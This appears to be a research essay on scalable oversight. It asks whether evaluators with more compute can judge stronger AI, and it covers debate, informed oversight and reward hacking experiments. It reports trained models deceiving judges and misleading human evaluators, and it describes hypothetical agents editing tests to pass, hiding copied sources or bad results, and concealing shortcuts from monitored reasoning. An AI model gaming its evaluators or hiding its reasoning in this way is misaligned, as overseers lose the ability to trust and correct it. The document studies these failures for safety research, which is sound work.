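The formula also assumes that every model benefits equally from thinking, so it uses one value of b. Ruiloba Portilla tested this assumption with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had nine times as much training and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. The smaller model gained more on an easier benchmark for customer-service agents. The gap may therefore widen on hard tasks if both models think longer. An evaluator would have to think more while developers hold the evaluatee to its limit.

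The benefit of extra thinking also depends on the method a model uses. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found no method that was best everywhere, based on more than 30 billion tokens generated with eight open models. But with the best method for each type of model, performance kept rising as compute increased.

The most recent comparison, from October 2026, is less encouraging for weak models. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues gave five cheap models up to four times their normal token allowance and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, which answered once. The best of the five was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. In mathematics, writing three answers and choosing among them raised its score from 46 out of 60 to 52, while Opus scored 57. Its best result on tasks that involve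 operating everyday apps was 82 out of 160, against 148 for Opus, and on work in a computer terminal it was 3 out of 30, against 13. It kept up with Opus only in programming, where it scored 99 out of 100 without any extra thinking.

These results don't rule out closing the gap with more thinking, because a fourfold allowance is small compared with the factors in the table above. But using the better model can be cheaper. At DeepSeek's peak prices, its model got 52 mathematics answers right at 18 cents per problem, while Opus got 57 right at 10 cents per problem. At half price, DeepSeek's model was slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. A developer would have reason to choose the weaker model as evaluator only if they couldn't trust the stronger one.

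In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Next, one of the five models, wrote at least one correct answer to 38 of the 60 mathematics problems but chose a correct one for only 30, one fewer than it solved by answering once. The extra computation produced right answers that the model then failed to recognise. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) recommends small models with many attempts as the best use of a total budget, but it counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. An evaluator can't be scored that way, because its job is to recognise the right answer.

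### People with more time

The reading experiment by Bowman and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much extra time helps people. Without the chatbot, people who had five minutes per story answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. In earlier research, people without a time limit scored about 94%. Reading a whole story takes three to six times as long as the five minutes allowed, and the extra time improved scores by up to 45 percentage points, though the 94% comes from a different group whose answers the researchers combined.

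Bowman and colleagues excluded one unusually good participant from each group's average. In the reading group, this person was apparently a very fast reader and scored 89% within five minutes, close to what others reach without a time limit. In the group that answered exam questions without being able to look anything up, the excluded participant, who was apparently good at trivia, scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%.

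In 2023, Rein and colleagues tested whether looking things up can make up for a lack of expertise. They had skilled people from other fields attempt the multiple-choice questions in their GPQA benchmark with unrestricted use of the web. These non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, only nine points above guessing. Experts in the subject got 65%. Models have since overtaken the experts, so the gap between a non-expert evaluator and the model would now be even larger.

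Half an hour is a short time, however, and with several years many of these people could have taken a degree in the subject. People learn while they think, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can learn only from what it keeps in its notes. The formula's distinction between training and thinking is therefore much less clear for a human evaluator.

This may be one reason why people made better use of long periods than AI agents did in RE-Bench, METR's 2024 comparison on machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. Ord uses METR's chart, in which the human line is much steeper, as an example of what good progress in using thinking time would look like. Those agents are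 now two years old, and Ruiloba Portilla found that on most benchmarks newer models keep improving over more tokens before they reach their best score. People therefore probably now need more than eight hours to overtake the best agents, if they still overtake them at all.

### The chimpanzee argument

According to the formula, a finite amount of extra thinking can make up for any gap in training. The common objection to Leong's proposal is that a chimpanzee would not discover relativity even in a million years. If this is right, no amount of thinking can close some gaps, and the gap between a human evaluator and a superintelligence might be one of them.

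Defenders answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, are capable of general reasoning. They think minds above that threshold differ only in speed, so a slower one can always match a faster one given enough time. The guest post on iterated distillation and amplification makes a similar assumption, but adds that the person needs enough memory and equally intelligent assistants.

The million years in the argument test memory as much as intelligence. Chimpanzees have existed for more than a million years without discovering relativity, but each lives a few decades and passes on little of what it learns, which is closer to a vast number of short runs than to one long run. People also went without relativity for most of their history, and they discovered it after they had writing, mathematics and accurate instruments. A person with unlimited time but no way of keeping notes might never have discovered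 it.

A better test compares how two minds improve as they get more time. If they differ only in speed, the slower mind needs a fixed multiple of the faster one's time to reach any given level, so on a chart with a logarithmic time axis its curve has the same shape but sits further to the right. If the weaker mind's curve is flatter, the multiple grows as the level rises, but the weaker mind can still match the stronger one with enough time. If its curve levels off below the other's, no amount of extra time will let it match the stronger mind.

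In several of the measurements, the weaker system differs from the stronger one in more than speed, so no fixed multiple of thinking time makes up the gap. The older Stockfish needed about six times as long to match the newer one in short games and perhaps 16 times as long in long ones. The two gpt-oss models improved at different rates on the same tasks. A fixed multiple does work over narrower ranges, such as among the weaker Hex players, and the reading test comes close to a pure difference in speed.

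The chimpanzee argument would have stronger support if the gains from extra thinking level off. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period, and that models with more training scored higher at any token budget. Suppose a weaker evaluator follows Jones's rate but gains nothing beyond 50 times its usual thinking. It could then match an evaluatee with about 28 times as much training, but it would stay behind one with a hundred times as much, however long it thought.

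These plateaus are weaker evidence than they look. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so every curve must flatten near the top. The data also mix many models, and some that wrote the most tokens may have been inefficient. The number of tokens that helps has mostly grown with newer models, so a plateau may partly reflect how well a model has learned to use its thinking time, which developers can improve without making the model larger.

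An evaluator also has an easier task than the one in the argument, because it only has to check relativity, not discover it. A good physics student can follow Einstein's derivation in far less time than the ten years Einstein needed, while a chimpanzee could not follow it however long it had. The important threshold for an evaluator is therefore the ability to understand a written argument. People meet that threshold for everything other people have discovered, but it is unknown whether they meet it for the work of a much more capable system, since every comparison here involves minds of fairly similar ability. Qwen3-Next's failure to recognise its own correct answers is a reason for caution even when abilities are that similar.

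## What an evaluator with more computation can still miss

Even an evaluator more capable than the AI system it judges can lack a fact that would change its verdict, because the system may not write down everything that led to its action. Paul Christiano named this the informed oversight problem. By contrast, a good physics student can follow Einstein's derivation because Einstein wrote it down.

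One of his examples is plagiarism. Developers train an AI to make original art, and the evaluator judges art better than the AI does in every respect. The AI copies a little-known picture that the evaluator has never seen. The evaluator correctly finds the picture excellent and gives it a high score. More time studying the picture wouldn't help, because nothing in it shows that somebody else made it first.

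The evaluator could use its extra time to compare the picture with others. If there are a million pictures the AI might have copied, copying one takes a single lookup, while finding the original takes up to a million comparisons. An evaluator with time for a thousand comparisons would find it one time in a thousand. Suppose the AI's own best work scores 6, while a copy scores 9 if the evaluator misses it and 0 if the evaluator recognises it. If the evaluator recognises a copy with probability q, copying scores 9(1 − q) on average, which is more than 6 whenever q is below 1/3. The evaluator would therefore need about 333,000 comparisons per picture to remove the advantage of copying.

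A searchable index of the million pictures would make exact copies easy to find, and the developers would have to build it only once. But it would find reworked copies less reliably, and developers build such a tool only for a fault they have thought of.

### When the evaluator knows everything the agent knows

Christiano's post *Adequate oversight* describes a favourable case in which this problem doesn't arise. The evaluator knows everything that the agent (the AI choosing an action) knows, and more. Let V be the true value of an action, A everything the agent knows, and B what only the evaluator knows or will find out. The agent's best estimate of the value is E[V | A], the average of V given A, and the evaluator's is E[V | A, B]. Since the agent doesn't know B, it can predict the evaluator's estimate only by averaging over everything B might turn out to be:

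E[ E[V | A, B] | A ] = E[V | A]

An agent might think that a software repair has a 70% chance of working and know that the evaluator will run more tests. It expects the tests to go well with probability 75%, in which case the evaluator would put the chance at 90%. If they go badly, the evaluator would put it at 10%. On average, the agent therefore expects the evaluator's estimate to be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, the same as its own. This follows from a standard rule of probability, the law of iterated expectations.

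In that case, an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score also picks the action it considers best. The evaluator can still be wrong, but the agent can't predict in which direction, so it can't exploit the error.

This derivation does not include extra computation, which helps only if it gives the evaluator everything in A. The evaluator and agent must also start from the same beliefs and reason correctly from what they know. The judges that Goel and colleagues tested did not meet this condition, because they favoured answers that contained the same mistakes they make. An agent that knew about such a bias could exploit it without hiding anything.

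### What the agent finds out on its own

The equality no longer holds once the agent thinks privately about a particular action and discovers something, C, that the evaluator does not learn. The agent's own estimate is now E[V | A, C], but it expects a score of E[ E[V | A, B] | A, C ], and the two can differ greatly.

While writing the repair, the agent might notice that it could edit the tests so that they always pass. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) mentions this as a cheat that AI systems often find when a programming environment is even slightly misconfigured. The agent thinks a program "repaired" this way has a 5% chance of working, but expects an evaluator who sees only the passing tests to put the chance at 90%. The honest repair would get 70%, so an agent that aims for a high score will cheat.

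An evaluator can be as capable as the agent and still miss an idea the agent had. Even a copy of the same model, given 20 times the thinking time, starts without that idea. If the idea comes up in one run out of a thousand, 20 fresh runs have only a 2% chance of producing it. The agent needs to have it only once, and over a million training runs it will have it about a thousand times.

Christiano also worried about what the agent learns in training, including a great deal about the world that nobody has written out. An evaluator built from many runs of an older model could study the same data, but Christiano saw no obvious way to guarantee that its explicit reasoning would recover everything the agent had learned.

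A cautious evaluator could refuse to reward any action whose benefits it can't foresee. When a forum commenter proposed roughly this, Christiano replied that it would make the AI uncompetitive, because the AI would have no reason to use knowledge that the evaluator lacks. The evaluator could instead reward whatever turns out well, but then the AI can benefit from hiding bad results. In Christiano's example, an owner rewards an AI for protecting them whenever no attack seems to have happened, so the AI can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. The commenter noted that people can make the same mistake without AI if they try many defences and keep one that happens to fool their detector. This seems right, so even a capable evaluator isn't safe if it judges by results.

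### How far extra computation reaches

The plagiarism example is a search through a million possibilities. Each additional yes-or-no uncertainty doubles the number of possibilities, so n of them give 2ⁿ. An evaluator with a thousand times as much computation can try a thousand times as many possibilities, which is enough to handle about ten more uncertainties, or 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The table shows the chance of finding one particular item among 2ⁿ when the evaluator has no clue where to look.

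| Possibilities | A billion tries | A trillion tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 93% | 100% |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 0.09% | 91% |
| 2⁵⁰ | about one in a million | 0.09% |
| 2⁶⁰ | about one in a billion | about one in a million |

With 2⁴⁰ possibilities, the thousandfold increase in computation turns near-certain failure into probable success. With 2³⁰, the evaluator hardly needs the increase, and with 2⁶⁰, it is nearly useless. An evaluatee can cancel an increase in the evaluator's computation by making the space of possibilities slightly larger, without an equal increase in its own computation.

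Looking ahead has the same limit. If a system chooses between two options at each step, d steps allow 2ᵈ different futures. An evaluator that can examine 10¹⁸ futures can therefore cover every possibility for the next 60 steps, because 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, so the same evaluator can cover only about four tokens, or a few words. Examining a thousand times as many futures would add about ten steps when there are two options per step, but less than one step when there are 50,000.

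Evaluators rarely have to search this blindly. A bug in a program usually produces a wrong value, and a programmer can check the value halfway through the run to learn which half contains the bug. If every check rules out half of what remains, 60 checks are enough for 2⁶⁰ possibilities. An evaluator's success therefore depends far more on whether its checks narrow the search than on how many it can run. The evaluatee often has information about where to look, so developers have tried to get that information from it.

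### Asking the evaluatee to explain

The simplest response to the informed oversight problem is to make the agent explain its action to the evaluator. If the explanation contains everything relevant that the agent discovered, the evaluator now has C and is back in the favourable case. For example, the evaluator might ask the artist AI which pictures it drew on and compare its work with only those.

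An AI that copied a picture to get a higher score has a reason to leave that picture out of the evidence it gives an evaluator. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and takes questions from a less capable judge. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The advisers had to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this can make consultancy look worse than it is, because an adviser may have to argue for an answer it would never have chosen. But when Kenton and colleagues let a model choose its own answer, the judge still couldn't tell when the model was wrong.

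*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that the judge ignore how convincing an explanation is and accept a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten of them. Ten checks that take little computation can therefore achieve as much as a thousandfold increase in blind search. Such checks are hard to find for claims like "this picture is original", where there may be nothing to test without the name of the copied picture.

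A developer can also give the evaluator the agent's written reasoning, and the experiments with monitors showed that this improves detection considerably. But the derivation above applies only if the text includes whatever made the agent choose the action. The text may omit this even without deliberate concealment, because a model can use knowledge in its parameters without putting it into words.

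### Letting a second AI look for the flaw

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI argues against the first in front of a judge. The judge doesn't need to know what the first AI knows if the second AI does.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then claims that a library called in one of those steps behaves differently. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the documentation is for another version. A person can now settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the code.

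If two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, the judge can ask both for the value halfway through. If they already disagree there, the error is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after 20 rounds only one is left, which the judge can check. The judge does only a tiny fraction of the computation done by the AI it is judging.

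In the original theory, both debaters had unlimited computation. Real debaters have limits, and under the original rules an honest one might need exponentially many steps to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. The judge must be more likely than not to accept a correct answer and to reject a wrong one, whatever the dishonest debater does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then makes errors rarer.

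One of their theorems covers any task that takes T steps and uses S units of memory. Ignoring constant factors, each debater needs T log T steps and the judge needs S log T. With T = 1,000,000 and S = 1,000, that is about 20 million steps for each debater and 20,000 for the judge, so the judge uses a thousandth as much computation as each AI it judges. The number of questions that need a human answer stays fixed regardless of the task's length. A person could check a thousand-page AI-written contract by reading a few sentences of it.

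In a debate, the judge relies on the opposing debater to find the flaw, and that debater does about as much work as the AI it criticises. The evaluator uses little computation relative to the AI it judges only if the opposing debater's work is left out. Debate therefore relies on two AIs having roughly equal computation, rather than on giving the evaluator a large advantage.

Besides being equal, the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time, and they must be good at predicting human judgements. Kenton and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantees hold only once training has reached a point where neither debater can improve. The theory also assumes that both debaters have the same input, so it doesn't cover an artist AI that copied a picture its opponent has never seen.

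### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The 2023 rules avoid one weakness of debate but require much more work from the AI, which has to write out its whole argument in advance. For a large program, that means documenting how and why every piece works. Debaters would save a lot of effort if they could break a claim into parts and go into detail only on the disputed ones. But a dishonest debater can then break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

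For example, before anyone had factored RSA-260, a quick test could show that it wasn't prime, but not what its factors were. Suppose a dishonest debater had claimed then that it was prime. To support this, the debater split the numbers up to its square root into a thousand ranges and claimed that each range contained no factor. Exactly one of those thousand claims is false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one without factoring the number, so it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of challenging the false one.

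In prover-estimator debate, the opponent can win without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims 99.9%. Those small doubts add up to 100%, so the whole argument could still be false. The prover doesn't know which range holds the factor either, so on average it gains nothing by challenging the estimator's probabilities, and it loses the debate.

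Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an estimator with not much more computation than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't improve on. They construct this estimator by letting the prover play repeatedly against itself. This works only once the prover's strategy is fixed, so in their theory the prover commits to a strategy before the estimator responds.

The method also rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion depends on all thousand parts being true, doubts of 0.1% about each can lead the method to reject it even when every part is true. If it needed only 900 of them, the same doubts would hardly matter, because the expected number of false parts would be one and the chance of more than 100 being false would therefore be under 1%. An honest prover therefore has to find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities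 of its parts change slightly. For a programmer, this might mean supplying enough tests that no single one is decisive. A prover with only unstable arguments loses even if it is right, because the method can't distinguish its case from an obfuscated one.

These guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, which is a weakness if a rare failure could be disastrous. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives a simpler method with worst-case guarantees for the same stable problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies methods that need only one AI, for computations that use human judgement along the way.

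Authors can also miss errors in their own long mathematical arguments. In an early version of the prover-estimator paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### Debate in front of real judges

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, with models as debaters and usually weaker models as judges. Debate helped most when the judge lacked information. In some tasks, only the debaters could read an article, and a tool confirmed that the passages they quoted came from it. Judges did better after a debate than when they answered without the article, but not as well as when they could read it themselves. When the judge had all the information and was just a weaker model, debate gave a small advantage or none. Debate also made judges harder to mislead. They rejected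 a wrong answer much more often when a debater chose to defend it than when a lone adviser did.

These experiments give stronger evidence that debate helps when an evaluator lacks information than when it lacks skill. Even that evidence is limited, because both debaters had read the article, whereas in the plagiarism case only one would have read the source.

Results since then are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped weaker judges on questions whose answers researchers could verify. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges but not weaker models. If that result holds up, the many experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may underestimate how much debate helps human judges. The same paper notes that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater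 win, which is one reason to try panels of different judges.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judge by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The researchers suggest that weak judges find an agreed answer easier to check than two sophisticated arguments, while strong judges learn from the conflict. The comparison used only one pair of models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. Two models that share a mistake could also agree on it without exposing it to the judge.

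### Short and long evaluations

The length of an evaluation may also change what is easiest for the AI, as Christiano argued in 2022 in a forum discussion of the post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In the post, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed building AI systems just good enough to help with alignment research, and having people evaluate their work. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike explains the hope behind such plans, which is that evaluating work should be easier than producing it, and that AI assistance should make evaluating easier still.

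John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that if developers select research that looks good to a reviewer, they also select research that fools the reviewer. Christiano agreed that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he thought this rapidly reverses as evaluations get longer, depending on the kind of work. An author who is making things up has to keep each new answer consistent with all the earlier ones, while an honest author can look at the facts. However, Christiano's long evaluations included critics about as well informed as the author, which assumes that much of the informed oversight problem is already solved. More time without such critics might achieve less.

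Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some look like good alignment proposals, and only some of those are good. Being good is a complicated extra requirement, so it should shrink the set exponentially. Another commenter illustrated this with 2²⁰⁰ persuasive proposals, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picked a persuasive proposal at random would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. Selecting harder for persuasiveness wouldn't help, so the 100 bits of information needed to narrow the persuasive proposals to the correct ones would have to come from somewhere else.

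Someone asked whether all those proposals would survive a week of Christiano's attention. The answer was that the number probably shrinks with time, perhaps from 2³⁰⁰ in a training loop to 2²⁵⁰ after Christiano had thought for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. These are guesses. In a blind search, thinking for a month instead of a day would divide the number by only about 2⁵. Here it divides the number by 2⁵⁰, because a person who understands a proposal can reject many similar ones for the same reason. After five years, there would still be 2⁵⁰ persuasive proposals for every correct one.

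Christiano thought the counting argument proved too much because it applies equally to human authors, whatever their intelligence. He only partly accepted that nearly everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He suggested imagining what would happen if people delegated the research to human sociopaths. Wentworth replied that people can examine the thinking that led to their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI's thinking may be so different from ours that faking a process people can follow would be easier for it than using one.

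Christiano thought it obviously wrong that evaluation stays as hard as production until the evaluator is almost perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. The counting argument seems weak as a prediction, since no AI picks at random from all persuasive documents. It is more accurate as a description of how little a developer can conclude from persuasiveness alone.

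Wentworth also thought evaluation is easy only in fields with precise concepts, such as mathematics and physics, and that alignment doesn't have them yet. Christiano doubted this, arguing that people can recognise a precise concept more easily than they can invent one. One commenter thought that recognising a good cipher, or an attack on one, is clearly easier than coming up with it. Another disagreed, citing AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good cipher must resist, and added that nobody can prove it secure even now. On this view, most of the work of evaluating is finding out what to look for, and a reviewer who starts without that knowledge may need decades. Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He is most optimistic about research that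 people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, and he would use that research to help automate more conceptual work safely.

Leike doubted that unaided people could reject every bad proposal, but he was fairly optimistic about people with AI assistance. He also noted that accepting bad proposals is worse than rejecting good ones. An evaluator who wrongly rejects good proposals can make up for it by using more computation to have the AI produce more of them, but more computation doesn't help an evaluator who accepts bad ones. If 1% of proposals are good, an evaluator who accepts one in a hundred good ones and one in a thousand bad ones will accept 10 good and 99 bad proposals out of 100,000, and 100 good and 990 bad out of a million.

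## What happens when the AI is trained against the evaluator

An evaluator that accepts one bad proposal in a thousand does far more damage in training than in a single round of selection, because training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the evaluator accepted. The model learns from each score by updating its parameters, while the evaluator usually starts every judgement with the same parameters and no memory of earlier ones. A compute ratio of 20 therefore lets the evaluator do 20 times as much thinking as the model about the current answer, but the model has already learned from every previous verdict.

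### A million scores against one judgement

Training an AI against an evaluator can require more than a million verdicts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024. That makes about 1.2 million scored answers, or nearly 10 million if the 1,024 counts questions and the model answers each one eight times. Their most thorough judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, which comes to more than a billion tokens over a full run, but it doesn't carry over any of its reasoning from one answer to the next.

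In each step, the model writes eight answers to the same question, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose seven answers score 5 and the eighth scores 9 because it contains something the judge overrates. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so the eighth answer has an A of about 2.6. If it had scored 5.1, its A would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. When nothing else separates the answers, slightly overrating a phrase therefore affects training as much as greatly overrating it.

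A trick that exploits such a weakness can start out very rare. Suppose it appears in one answer in 100,000, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.01. It then appears in 1% of answers after 700 steps, 17% after 1,000 and 60% after 1,200. A developer watching the average score would see almost no change for most of the run, then a sudden jump.

More thinking per judgement helps only if it removes evaluator errors that the model can learn to cause. Suppose two evaluators each catch 99% of faults on a fixed test with 100 equally common kinds of fault. The first has a 1% chance of missing any fault, whatever its kind. The model gains nothing by replacing one kind of fault with another, so training discourages them all. The second always catches 99 of the kinds and never catches the last. Training removes those 99 kinds, and this evaluator then misses every fault that remains, even though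 it has not changed.

### Reasoning judges in a training run

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (a different team from the one that built DeepSeek's judge) tested whether judges that reason give better results in training as well as on fixed tests. Their reference judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to high reasoning effort, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples.

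The judges without reasoning learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then practised for a reward of

1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that predicted 7 when the reference judge had given 9 earned 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95.

Liu and colleagues then trained three small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the smaller judges' scores. They used the reference judge only to check the models' answers to 1,000 new requests at different points in training. A model was reward hacking if its scores from its training judge rose while its scores from the reference judge fell.

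All three models hacked the reward when they trained on judges without reasoning. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the reference judge rated them worse and worse. A larger judge delayed this decline and let the reference scores peak higher first, but did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, at four strengths with their largest judge, and the model hacked the reward at every strength.

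Models trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to deceive the reference judge instead of doing what the user had asked. Extra thinking had at first seemed to solve the problem, because the models' scores rose with both the training judge and the reference judge, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception by reading the answers. The 100 answers they inspected from one model all used the same strategy.

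The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. One creative-writing benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of these comparisons, which ranked it above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. The other two models did not do as well on this benchmark. GPT-4.1 and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, which may partly explain why one strategy worked on both.

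The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the reference judge before training began, and the results of training an AI against each judge. An agreement score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Reasoning tokens | Agreement | Result of training on its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | none | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14 billion, given a list of criteria for each request | none | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
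| 8 billion, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8 billion, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Higher reference scores than at low effort |
| 8 billion, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Very high reference scores, earned by deception |

A fixed test would not have predicted these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge with a list of criteria agreed with the reference judge slightly more often than the high-effort reasoning judge did, yet models trained on it hacked the reward in a way the reference judge could detect. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them the reference judge's reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 85.1 for agreement, against 85.9 for one that had imitated the reasoning, but the models trained on the first judge could deceive only that judge.

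A likely explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge also learns its weaknesses. Training a model on that judge's scores is then close to training it on the reference judge's own scores. Raising the judge's thinking time from 43 to 982 tokens made it a closer copy. It also made the failure harder to detect, because the reference judge, which was supposed to reveal reward hacking, now rewarded it too.

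The compute ratio in this experiment was not especially high. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, so an 8-billion-parameter judge writing 982 tokens did roughly half as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter model writing a full-length answer. The ratio was higher for shorter answers. A ratio of 100 might have given a better result, but the reference judge, a much larger model thinking at high effort, accepted the same deceptive answers, so more thinking of the same kind probably would not have been enough.

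### Human evaluators with a time limit

People can also become worse judges of a model as it trains. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small, now very old models. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage and decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

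Having people score every answer in training would have taken too long, so Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes. For the reading questions, the reward came from a model that predicted human ratings. For programming, people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

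| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, ratings of general chatbot answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time after training. They made at least as much effort as before. The reading group used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often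 passed all of the students' tests.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how much more time would have helped. It does show a danger in replacing slow judgement with a fast imitation. The reward in the first row came from a model trained on judgements people made without a time limit. The imitation lost the protection their extra time gave, and the error rate rose more than in either of the other rows. Christiano's scheme has the same weakness if a fast model predicts most of the slow evaluator's grades.

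The reward caused the problem, not training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### Evaluators with known flaws

In both experiments, researchers discovered the evaluators' weaknesses only after training had exploited them. In a smaller study based on the word game Codenames, researchers deliberately built weaknesses into the evaluator. A language model gave a one-word clue, and a fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guessed a bad one. The true score was the number of good words it guessed before that. A simulated overseer estimated this score by comparing words, and the researchers could weaken it by having it ignore some of the bad words.

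When the model trained on a careless overseer's estimates, the true score levelled off while the estimates kept rising. The researchers then paid the model directly for deception. If O is the overseer's score and F is the score a flawless overseer would have given, the reward was

O + α(O − F)

so a higher α made each undeserved point more valuable. At α = 0.375, the true score fell by about 0.65 words, while the careless overseer's score fell by only 0.05. A developer who saw only the overseer's score would hardly have noticed the change.

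The researchers also tried two ways of helping the overseer. In one, the model listed the words its clue was meant for, so the overseer didn't have to search all the good words. In the other, a critic model named a bad word it predicted the program would guess too early, so the overseer didn't have to search the bad words either. A flawless overseer made 9.0 comparisons per clue on its own, 4.5 with the list and 2.3 with the critic. However, training took more computation and the final scores were slightly lower.

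Each kind of help either removed a flaw completely or did nothing for it. When the list removed the overseer's only flaw, rewarding the model for deception made no difference, because there was nothing left to exploit. Neither kind helped an overseer whose comparisons were biased. These results follow from how the researchers programmed the overseers, so they illustrate a principle but do not test it on people. More thinking time could also fix an overseer that skips words, since it only has to check the words it left out, but checking every word would not correct biased comparisons.

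### Penalising the written reasoning

An evaluator can judge a model better if it reads the model's written reasoning, so developers may also train the model on that reasoning. Suppose they penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, but taking the shortcut still earns a higher reward. The model then earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. An evaluator that relied on the reasoning would report a large improvement, even though it had lost much of its ability to detect shortcuts.

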